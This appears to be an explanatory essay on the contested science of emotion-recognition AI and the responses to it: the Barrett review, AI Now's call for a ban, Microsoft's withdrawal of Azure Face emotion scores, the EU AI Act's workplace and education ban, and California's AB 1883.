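# Calls to ban emotion-recognition AI, and the limits placed on Affectiva's industry

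## The 2019 call for a ban and Kate Crawford's critique

Emotion AI is software that infers how people feel from their faces, voices, bodily signals or writing. Advertisers use it to test commercials, and carmakers use it to watch drivers. Some employers and schools have tried it on job applicants and students. Critics call the face-reading part "affect recognition". They argue that a face does not contain the information vendors claim to extract from it, and that employers, schools and police should not have that information even if it did.

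Affectiva, one of the companies that created this market, came out of the MIT Media Lab in 2009. Its founders were Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist who had worked on teaching machines to recognise expressions, and Rosalind Picard, the MIT professor who named the field of affective computing. The company sold software that scored viewers' faces through a webcam while they watched advertisements, and it licensed the same technology, Affdex, to developers and researchers. By 2018 it was also offering carmakers a system to monitor occupants' emotions and attention. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021.

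### From muscle movement to emotion label

A program like Affdex finds the face in each frame of a video, scores the movements of the facial muscles, and maps combinations of movements to emotions. Most tools take their units of measurement from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. In an example from *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, action units 1 (inner brow raised), 4 (brow lowered) and 15 (lip corners pulled down) together count as sadness, and stronger movements count as stronger sadness. Affdex gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of seven emotions: anger, sadness, disgust, joy, surprise, fear and contempt.

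Scoring the muscle movements is a fairly ordinary problem in computer vision. In good light, with the face turned to the camera and the expression posed, software agrees with expert human coders more than 90% of the time. Everyday pictures are harder, and in a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images scored below 83%. Some errors come from the shape of the face. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* reports that a manual check of implausible scores found the software had scored eyebrow shape or makeup as a raised inner brow, and so as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear.

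Better cameras and models can reduce such mistakes, but whether the final mapping from action units to emotion labels is right depends on a theory about people. Basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed from cross-cultural research, holds that a few emotions have facial expressions that people everywhere recognise. *From seeing to showing* lists them as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The theory allows for variation, such as when a person suppresses a scowl at work or follows a local custom about who may look angry at whom. But it assumes that each emotion has a core configuration of the face from which an observer can diagnose it. A program that turns action units into emotion labels depends on something like that assumption being true.

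Ekman's early evidence from Papua New Guinea was more mixed than the theory's later standing suggests. He told members of the Fore people short emotional stories and asked them to show how their faces would look. He then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose an emotion from a list of six. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 18% for fear.

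### The 2019 review and the evidence since

In July 2019 five scientists published a long examination of this assumption, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). They drew on more than 1,000 published findings, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), where one of them worked. The lead author, Lisa Feldman Barrett, is a psychologist at Northeastern University and a long-standing critic of Ekman's theory, though her co-authors included a computer-vision researcher, Aleix Martinez. The team asked whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected face, whether they make it only in that state, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

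To assess reliability, the reviewers relied largely on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face during emotional events 22% of the time on average, and rates for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The average was above chance but far below the 70% that the reviewers, following an earlier convention in the field, required for strong evidence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison put the rate of scowling during anger at about 25%.

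Most studies never reported how often people scowl when they are not angry, so the rate is largely unknown. A made-up example shows why it matters. Suppose a camera samples 1,000 moments of an employee's day, and the employee is angry in 100 of them. The employee scowls in 25% of the angry moments and in 5% of the others, because of concentration or bright light. The camera would then record 25 angry scowls and 45 others. Software that treats every scowl as anger would be wrong about 45 of the 70 scowls and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

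The review also includes cases in which facial expressions did not carry their expected meaning. In one field study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced the smile that researchers had long taken as the sign of genuine happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly the universal sign of fear, as a threat. The strongest support for the theory came from experiments that made participants choose from a short list of emotion words, which inflates agreement. Much of that agreement disappeared when participants could use their own words.

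Barrett and colleagues concluded that one cannot confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile without knowing the context, and that commercial systems detect facial movements, not emotional expressions. They named Affectiva and Microsoft among the companies that claimed to read emotions automatically.

In an older validation cited in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, Affdex judged valence (whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant) with 73% accuracy on photographs of textbook expressions and 55% on video. Newer multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, label expressions directly from a picture without scoring facial muscles. In tests described in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), four such models passed 60% accuracy overall. Some exceeded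 70% on the easier collections of faces, but the best reached only about 50% on the harder ones. Most recognised happiness more than 80% of the time and contempt almost never. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores have probably risen.

Higher scores would not answer Barrett's objection, however, because such tests mostly measure agreement with labels that onlookers gave to the pictures. Several studies from 2026 compared onlookers' labels with people's own reports. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of human observers, but 0.69 to what the people themselves reported. The two figures come from separate experiments, and memory may account for part of the difference because participants reported their feelings only afterwards.

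In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had twenty people talk with a humanoid robot while one program analysed their faces and a language model analysed their words. In these live conversations too, the emotions the facial program detected differed significantly from those people reported feeling. People kept a serious, concentrated "poker face" even when they were enjoying themselves, and the analysis of their words was considerably more reliable. Twenty people in a laboratory is a small sample, but one would also expect a concentrated face from an applicant in a job interview or a student in class.

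The problem also affects voice and text. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) took voice and text models trained on observers' labels and tested them on speakers' own ratings, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is none. In natural monologues, agreement on how calm or excited the speaker felt was close to zero. Agreement on how positive or negative the speaker felt was about 0.3, but it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 in passages that a language model judged to be about something of personal importance to the speaker. The software's user has no simple way to know from a face when people are talking about something that matters to them.

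### AI Now's recommendation and the case of HireVue

The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University founded by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, had addressed the subject before Barrett's review appeared. Crawford also worked at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sold emotion recognition. In *AI Now Report 2018*, published that December, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) called for "stringent regulation" of both facial recognition and affect recognition. They wanted national laws with strong oversight and clear limits, a right for communities to refuse the technology, and a high threshold for consent. They also wrote that the claims of affect recognition lacked robust scientific evidence, and they were particularly worried about its use in hiring, insurance, education and policing. They named Affectiva, which promised to make driving safer by monitoring drivers'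 emotions, and wrote that there was little evidence that such systems worked across different individuals, contexts and cultures.

A year later, the *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) went beyond calling for regulation. Its first recommendation was that regulators ban affect recognition in important decisions that affect people's lives and access to opportunities, and that AI companies stop deploying it until they do. Its examples were decisions about who gets an interview or a job, what a person pays for insurance, how much pain a patient is in, and how a student is performing at school. The report gave the contested science behind the technology as its reason. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the AI Now Institute made the ban its top priority because science did not justify the technology and there was still time to stop it spreading.

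The proposed ban covers only the use of the software in decisions about people's lives. Testing an advertisement on paid volunteers involves no such decision, and neither does an alarm for a drowsy driver, so a legislature could have adopted the ban in full and left much of Affectiva's business alone. The request that companies stop deploying the technology is harder to limit to those decisions, because it does not repeat the ban's list of them.

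AI Now's chief example from hiring was HireVue, which sold remote video interviews to employers such as Hilton and Unilever. Its software analysed candidates' facial movements, tone of voice and speech patterns, and the company did not tell them their scores. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. HireVue's spokeswoman, Kim Paone, answered that many candidates had benefited because the technology helped to remove the very significant human bias in hiring. Biometric Update reprinted her remarks in *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*.

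Paone's answer does not address whether a candidate's facial movements predict how well they will do the job. Human interviewers are biased, and a program can at least apply one rule to everybody, but a rule with no bearing on the job would still turn people away for no reason. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from its new assessments, saying that it added little to what its software could already predict from candidates' words, which it continued to score.

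### Crawford's argument and the replies

Crawford developed the case in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) and in articles the same year for *Nature* and *The Atlantic*. Much of her argument is historical. She begins with physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character, and then turns to the nineteenth-century neurologist Duchenne de Boulogne, who photographed patients while he moved their facial muscles with electric current. The idea that faces can be read continues, in her account, through Ekman's expeditions and into machine learning. This history helps explain why engineers accepted Ekman's categories so readily when psychologists were still arguing about them, though it does not by itself prove the categories wrong. Ekman's short list of emotions and his coding manual gave engineers what they needed to label pictures.

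Her point about training data is a stronger scientific objection. Early machine-learning datasets of faces consisted largely of people performing expressions on request. Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces match Ekman's configurations much better than the faces people make when they feel an emotion. They suggested that a posed angry face may show what people believe anger looks like. A model that trains on posed pictures and passes a test made of them has learned a convention for depicting emotions.

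This applies less directly to Affectiva, which gathered much of its material from people watching videos at home. Crawford writes that the company had collected the expressions of more than 10 million people from 87 countries, and that workers based mainly in Cairo labelled them by hand. She also notes that other firms had licensed Affectiva's products to assess job candidates and judge whether students were paying attention, among other things. AI Now wanted to ban these uses, which had grown out of software that Affectiva sold mainly for advertising.

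Part of Crawford's argument is about power and would hold even if the science improved. In 2018 she and her co-authors at AI Now objected to "locating the arbiter" of a person's real emotions outside that person. They gave the example of American doctors in the 1960s who diagnosed Black people with schizophrenia for supporting the civil rights movement. An accurate system would not remove this worry and might make it worse, because a manager who could reliably detect resentment would know something that employees can now keep to themselves. AI Now's 2019 recommendation, however, relies mainly on the contested science, so a sufficiently accurate product would weaken it.

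Affectiva's founders have not generally replied that a smile always means happiness. In her memoir *Girl Decoded* (2020) and elsewhere, el Kaliouby has argued for larger and more diverse data, signals beyond the face, and explicit consent from the people recorded. Diverse data addresses the complaint about posed pictures and helps the software score muscle movements on different kinds of face. But as long as the labels come from onlookers, training on more pictures brings the software's output closer to onlookers' judgments, and the studies of 2026 found that onlookers and the people they watch often disagree.

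Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, two leading proponents of basic emotion theory, also concede part of Barrett's case. They have written that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. They and others attribute the variation to culture and to people's control over their own faces. Even if they are right, a camera at a job interview does not record how much an applicant is suppressing their expressions.

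A better defence of the software is that people also judge expressions poorly. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports that human observers classify spontaneous expressions correctly between 15% and 65% of the time, and automated systems between 50% and 70%. If interviewers are going to judge faces anyway, a program may do it no worse, and a ban would not necessarily leave sound human judgment in place. But the inference is still not good enough to decide who gets a job, and one program can repeat the same mistake about an applicant at every employer that uses it.

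Adding context is the reply with the most scientific support, and Barrett and colleagues partly agree with it. They recommended combining the face with posture, voice, heart activity, surroundings and the presence of other people, preferably in models fitted to one individual at a time. Picard co-wrote one of the studies they cited as an example. The results from Dragut and from El-Tawil, where words and personal significance made the difference, also support using context. But every added signal is another kind of surveillance. A system that tracked an employee's pulse, gaze and companions all day might well answer the objection that the inference is invalid, but it would also give the employer far more of the knowledge that Crawford thinks no employer should have.

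Consent addresses only the question of power, since agreeing to a measurement does not make it accurate. How much consent means also depends on the consequences of refusing. The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota piloted a system built on Microsoft's tools that estimated students' emotions through a classroom webcam, and Whittaker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had told the students. Telling them would have been an improvement, but a student who objected would still have had to find another class. By contrast, someone on an advertising panel who objects can switch off the webcam and lose only a small fee.

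## Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion inference from Azure Face

The AI Now Institute had asked companies to stop deploying affect recognition before any law required them to. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew it from one product, Azure Face, part of the cloud computing service it sells to other businesses.

A developer sends Azure Face a photograph through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and gets back data about each face. Until 2022 those data could include estimates of age and gender, whether the person was smiling, descriptions of hair and makeup, and emotion scores. Melodi Dincer and Kate Crawford list the emotion labels in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project* (2022), a submission to the Federal Trade Commission: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Apart from "neutral", these are the emotions that Affdex scored.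 Microsoft's technology could also analyse a crowd in real time and give each person a serial number, an estimated age and gender, and an emotion.

### What changed on 21 June 2022

Microsoft stopped offering the emotion scores to new customers on the day of the announcement and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It retired the estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup on the same timetable.

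Microsoft continued to sell face identification, but customers now had to apply for it and explain how they would use it. According to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, a July 2022 Microsoft service notice, the requirement covered two functions of Azure Face: Identify, which establishes who somebody is, and Verify, which confirms that they are who they claim to be. Fortune reported that Uber, for example, used Microsoft's technology to check that the person driving matched the driver's account. Existing customers had a year to get approval.

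Face detection remained open to everyone. It locates a face in an image and returns details such as head angle, blur, glasses and the positions of facial landmarks. Developers could in principle still feed those landmarks into their own emotion classifiers, even though Microsoft had withdrawn its ready-made emotion inference.

### Microsoft's reasons

The retirement came with the publication of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page set of internal rules for product teams. The Standard divides principles into goals, and goals into steps that teams must complete. Under accountability, for instance, it requires impact assessments, data governance and human oversight. Its "Fit for Purpose" goal requires a product to be suited to the problem it is meant to solve, and Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, presented Azure Face's emotion scores as a case where this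 goal applied.

Crampton wrote in her post for Microsoft (2022) that experts inside and outside the company had cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups, and heightened privacy concerns. Sarah Bird, a product manager in the Azure AI unit, gave the same reasons in Microsoft's post for customers. She added that open access to such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

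Microsoft's scientific reasons closely resemble those of the Barrett review. If psychologists cannot agree on what counts as anger, an anger score has no settled quantity to measure. If the link between a face and a feeling varies from one setting to another, a general-purpose service is a particularly bad way to sell emotion inference, because the seller does not know the setting. Neither post gave error rates for the scores Microsoft was retiring.

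Lauren Rhue (2018) conducted an outside test of the product in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*. She ran a public set of photographs of professional basketball players through Microsoft's Face API and a competing service, Face++. She compared the emotion scores of Black and white players, then matched players by how much they were smiling so that differences in smiles could not explain differences in scores.

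Both programs assigned more negative emotions to Black players. Rhue reports in *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, her article for The Conversation, that on average Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white faces, while Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ rated Black players angrier at every degree of smiling. In the ratings from Microsoft's service, the gap appeared when a player's expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened.

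Her example is two smiling players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward. Microsoft's service gave both happiness scores above 90%, but it rated Collison less happy and gave him a small contempt score, while Hayward's was zero. Face++ gave Collison an anger score nearly as high as his happiness score.

Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study cannot establish which individual scores were wrong. A threefold ratio can also be a small absolute difference, as the traces of contempt in Collison's score suggest. But a systematic difference between groups with matching smiles is hard to defend in a product that employers might use. Microsoft's service also did worst on ambiguous expressions, which are more likely than broad smiles when an applicant is listening to an interviewer's question.

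Neither Crampton nor Bird mentioned Rhue's study. In the same post, Crampton credited outside research for a change to another product. A March 2020 study had found that speech-to-text programs across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers, and she wrote that Microsoft then brought in a sociolinguist and widened its data collection.

Crawford's post at Microsoft Research also raises the question of whether she influenced the withdrawal. She was still there in 2021, when Biometric Update's *Can AI spot this emotion?* remarked that she had kept her job after criticising the technology in public, and in November 2022, when she wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. Crampton's "experts inside the company" could have included her, but Crampton named nobody, and no source shows that Crawford's critique influenced the decision. Crawford and Dincer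 linked the withdrawal to Microsoft's multiyear review of its AI products. A Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2022) reported that Microsoft had been examining the science behind emotion recognition since at least 2021.

Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University who leads the Emotional AI Lab, thought Microsoft was certainly aware of the leading critics, including AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker. He also pointed to Europe's draft AI Act and to the Federal Trade Commission, where Whittaker was by then a senior adviser. As an outsider, he found it hard to say how much pressure had come from within the company.

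### How far the withdrawal went

McStay told reporters, in an answer published as the Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, that critics should read the announcement closely before celebrating. Crampton had ruled out "open-ended API access" to emotion inference from faces, which is narrower than ruling out the inference itself. The retirement applied only to Azure Face. She promised careful analysis of every other system that claimed to infer emotions, whether from faces or anything else, which McStay considered much weaker than a promise to stop.

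He suspected that withdrawing emotion inference from Azure Face had been easy for Microsoft, because a company loses little by dropping a feature that does not work and damages its reputation. He wanted all of Microsoft to stop processing any data about emotion or related bodily states. The only exception he would consider was an avatar that copies a user's expression on screen without labelling or recording it.

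His concern about Microsoft's other work had some basis. A 2020 patent, *Meeting Insight Computing System*, describes scoring meetings from participants' expressions, bodily states and behaviour, as well as temperature, noise and seat comfort. AffectiveSpotlight, another Microsoft project, shows speakers the more expressive members of an online audience. Neither depends on selling emotion scores through Azure Face.

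Microsoft also kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings aloud to people who are blind or have low vision. The app can tell a user that the person in front of them looks happy and estimate that person's age. According to Analytics Insight's *Google and Microsoft call emotion AI risky but only limits usage*, Microsoft said these users had told it the feature was important to them because it narrowed the gap with sighted people.

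Describing a face to a blind user is a different task from assessing a job applicant, though the exception seems inconsistent because psychologists' disagreement about emotions applies to both. A sighted person in the room also has only an impression of somebody's face, and the app gives the user something similar, with no score for an employer to store or act on. Agreement with onlookers is therefore close to what the user needs, whereas an employer who wants to know what an applicant really feels needs more. The bias that Rhue found would still matter, since a user might hear that a Black acquaintance looked less friendly than a white one with the same expression. The person whose face the app describes may also not have agreed to it.

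Microsoft has tightened its rules for customers since 2022. By 2024, the *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred them from using the service to infer emotional states from facial expressions or movements. The *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* applied a similar rule to the OpenAI models Microsoft rents out and extended it to speech patterns. This closed a gap, because a model that can describe any picture can describe a mood without a special feature for it.

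In February 2025 the company merged these documents into one code for all its AI services. The April 2025 version, apparently still current in 2026, forbids customers from trying to infer people's emotional states from "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics". Customers may still detect the position of the mouth, such as a smile or a frown. Microsoft had retired its smile detector in 2022 along with the emotion scores, so the newer rule is closer to Barrett's distinction between a facial movement and a feeling.

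As written, Microsoft's code goes further than AI Now's proposed ban, which covered only important decisions about people's lives. The code bars customers from using Microsoft's services to infer the emotions of even a consenting volunteer watching an advertisement, and it applies in countries that have no such law. But the rule is a contract term, so Microsoft decides whether to cut off a customer who breaks it, and an employer can switch to another supplier. The code also binds customers but not Microsoft, whose own products go through the internal reviews that the Standard requires.

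Patent filings suggest that large technology companies are still interested in sensing emotion, including at work. *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, described patents filed in the past few years by Microsoft to record body language and expressions in meetings, by Amazon to track emotions through the voice, and by Nvidia to infer them from audio. In July 2026, *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) described a Meta patent for a device that would record continuously and guess the wearer's feelings from signs such as sighs and laughter.

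These filings are only evidence of ideas. Most patents never reach the market, as the column points out, and a large company may file one just to keep an option open. The details also vary. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings* describes a patent application for animated meeting avatars in which users could tell the system that their resting frown means "neutral", or hide negative emotions entirely. This would give them some control over how they are labelled, unlike applicants assessed by hiring software. The column did name one existing service, from the Californian start-up Imentiv AI, which claims to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices.

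### Google and Amazon

Google had acted on similar doubts before Microsoft. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story published by Euronews, reports that in 2020 a council of more than a dozen senior Google executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotion, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The decision blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add to its image-analysis tool. In 2021 another committee put the tool's four existing labels (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) under review, and the company considered replacing them with descriptions of movements such as frowning and smiling.

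Google kept the four labels, and in 2026 *Detecting faces*, a page of Google Cloud's documentation, still showed developers how to get a rating for each one, from very unlikely to very likely. The cultural objection that ruled out 13 new emotions seems to apply to sorrow and anger as well.

Amazon has also kept its emotion labels. Its image-analysis service, Rekognition, returns labels such as happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm and fear, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Dincer and Crawford reported in 2022 that high-volume customers paid less than a tenth of a cent per image, and that Amazon suggested on its website that shops could follow their customers' emotional states from place to place. AWS's *FaceDetail* documentation still listed the labels in September 2026.

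Amazon warns that the result describes only the appearance of a face and that customers should not treat it as a person's internal emotional state. For example, someone pretending to be sad may not be sad. Amazon thereby concedes Barrett's main point, but a customer who receives the word "sad" with a confidence score of 95 will probably take it to describe the person. Google's abandoned idea of reporting a frown as a frown would have made the warning largely unnecessary. The terms in AWS's *Emotion* include no general prohibition like Microsoft's. They forbid uses that violate the EU Artificial Intelligence Act or any other applicable law, so legislation mostly determines what a customer may do with the labels.

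## The bans in the European Union and California

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the law Amazon's terms refer to, did not ban emotion recognition. It listed emotion recognition by police and by migration and border authorities as "high-risk", a category of uses that are allowed under certain conditions. That part of the list did not include employers or schools, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

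In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to adopt a much broader ban. They called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited everywhere, except for a few well-specified health or research purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* quotes the opinion. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, joined the call for a general ban that November.

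In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments for a partial ban on emotion recognition, covering workplaces, education, law enforcement and border management. The last two were dropped in negotiations with national governments, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans the technology only in workplaces and education institutions. Police and border guards may still use it under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

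Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban in recital 44, part of the Act's preamble. The first is that the software has "limited reliability" and generalises poorly, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The second is that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be measuring, who could be treated unfavourably as a result. Crawford makes the same two criticisms, that the science is weak and the power unequal. Weak science would justify a ban in shops as much as in offices, so only unequal power can explain why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools. Even that doesn't fully explain the limit, because the ban leaves out border checkpoints, where travellers are less able to refuse than most employees.

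### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban applies to vendors as well as employers and schools. It took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published its interpretation in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

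The ban's verb, "infer", is narrower than the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which covers identifying or inferring emotions or intentions. The Commission treats the ban as covering identification too, such as matching a face to a pre-programmed emotion. It also says a vendor cannot avoid the ban by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. Whether the ban covers intentions is less certain. The Commission's guidelines mention them alongside emotions, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the article itself mentions only emotions. It gives the example of software that watches an employee's face in meetings and predicts that they are about to resign.

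The Commission interprets the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The article does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission applies that definition so that the ban has a similar scope to the Act's other rules on the technology. The concerns in Recital 44 also refer to biometric data. Biometric data includes faces, voices, gestures, gait, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm, but not the content of what someone types, so the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text.

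The breadth of the category is disputed. Under the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission applies the Act's version. Under another recital, however, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court took this to mean that the software must be able to identify people, many emotion recognition products would escape the ban, because a program can score a frown without identifying the person.

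The Act's preamble classes fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The distinction makes sense for a driver who is falling asleep, but it is harder to apply to stress, which has both bodily and mental symptoms. The Commission never classifies stress directly, but it does not allow employers to monitor stress levels generally, which suggests it treats stress as closer to an emotion.

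Software may also detect an obvious expression if it draws no conclusion about feeling. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but the ban covers a system that concludes from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy. The rule gives legal force to Barrett's distinction between a facial movement and an emotion. It also leaves an obvious loophole, because a manager who receives a weekly smile count for each cashier can draw the forbidden conclusion without the software's help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed the complaint about HireVue, warned the Dutch data protection authority that vendors might exploit this distinction.

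### Recruitment, customers and students

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars, building sites and video calls. In its view, the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The article does not mention job applicants, but the Commission includes them because the imbalance of power already exists during recruitment. Employers therefore may not use emotion recognition in interviews or probationary periods. The Commission's list of prohibited uses includes monitoring a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in its video calls, so the kind of meeting analysis Microsoft described in its 2020 patent would also be a problem.

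Customers do not get the same protection. A call centre may track a caller's anger by voice, for example to help the agent cope, but it may not track the agent's. A supermarket may use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery if it takes care not to track staff, but it may not film its cashiers to see whether they are happy. Phone recordings usually include both speakers, so compliance depends on what the company does with the agent's half. The Commission also lets a call centre use emotion recognition to train its agents if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect appraisal or promotion, though agents would have to trust their employer on this.

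Similar limits apply to schools and universities. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety, and it may not measure students' interest or attention in class. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that detects emotions, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. Drama students and trainee teachers may practise with emotion recognition in role-play if it does not affect their marks.

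It is less clear whether the ban covers research on students. The data protection authorities had wanted an exception for research, but the final article has none. The Act does exclude AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Neither exclusion clearly covers a psychologist who uses a commercial product to study student volunteers, and the Commission gives no example of this kind. iMotions, which sells such research software, argues that the ban does not apply because the volunteers are not taking part as students. This reading fits the purpose of the rule, at least when a student can refuse without consequences.

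### The medical and safety exception

The Commission wants the exception read narrowly. Therapeutic use covers only certified medical devices, and safety covers only protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer still may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression in office staff, even to help them. An employer may measure stress or concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but only if no less intrusive method would work and the data are not used for anything else, such as performance reviews.

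The exception is somewhat at odds with the Act's doubts about reliability, because software that cannot tell whether an employee is angry is no better at it when the employee is operating a crane. The Commission mentions benefits in health treatment and diagnosis and cites a 2007 article on autism that Affectiva's founders, el Kaliouby and Picard, wrote with the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. An autistic employee who uses software to help interpret colleagues' expressions is in much the same position as a blind person using Microsoft's Seeing AI.

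### Duties outside the ban, fines and enforcement

The Act generally allows emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools but classes it as high-risk. An advertiser may, for instance, put up a billboard that changes its message according to passers-by's expressions, as long as it does not break the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation. The high-risk rules require the provider to manage risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. The organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions and, in some cases, assess the effect on fundamental rights.

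These rules do not apply yet. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment, which came into force on 27 July 2026, kept the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, except for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. For now, the Act's specific rules on emotion recognition require the advertiser only to notify passers-by, and the police may not have to do so.

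Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which authorities enforce the prohibitions, so for a year and a half the practice was illegal for employers but the enforcement system was not fully running.

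In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in voice recordings. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority wanted the employees' interests assessed separately because of their subordinate position, which is close to the reasoning in recital 44. But its order also protected customers, so data protection law can sometimes stop a use that Article 5(1)(f) allows.

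### California's AB 1883

California's law applies only to employers. The governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 853 of that year's statutes. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Under the chaptered text, which CalMatters reproduces in *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use a workplace surveillance tool with artificial intelligence on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about" an individual's emotional state. An employer also may not use such a tool to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous-system activity. The act has no stated starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule for new statutes.

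The law covers private and public employers, including cities and the University of California. It exempts the development of aircraft for the national airspace and of products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. That exemption applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. They can seek court orders, punitive damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. The text does not define what counts as one violation. For a call centre that monitors 200 agents, the maximum penalty would be $500 if the whole system is one violation, $100,000 if each agent is, and far more if each call is. An earlier version of the bill let employees sue. Legislators removed that right from the bill's summary, but the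 final text still lists an employee among those who "may recover a penalty", and courts may have to decide what this means.

The safety clause is even less clear. The April 2026 version allowed surveillance tools for safety only if their AI did not infer emotions or collect neural data, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1883* (2026). The final version permits an employer to use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" in the ban. An employer can read this as allowing any tool that ensures safety, as well as any tool that does nothing prohibited. An employee's lawyer could reply that the condition at the end also applies to safety tools, as it did in April.

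The grammar favours the employer, I would say, and so does the removal of April's explicit condition.

The bill's history is of limited help. The official summary of one intermediate version listed safety as an outright exemption, but a later amendment deleted it from the summary.

SmartCap, a headband for miners and other workers, measures brain activity to detect fatigue. In the EU it would fall outside the ban because fatigue is a physical state. In California its readings count as neural data, so an employer could use it only if the safety clause is a separate permission. The same reading of the clause would let an employer scan staff for anger in order to prevent violence, because the act does not define safety or limit it to what is strictly necessary, as the Commission does.

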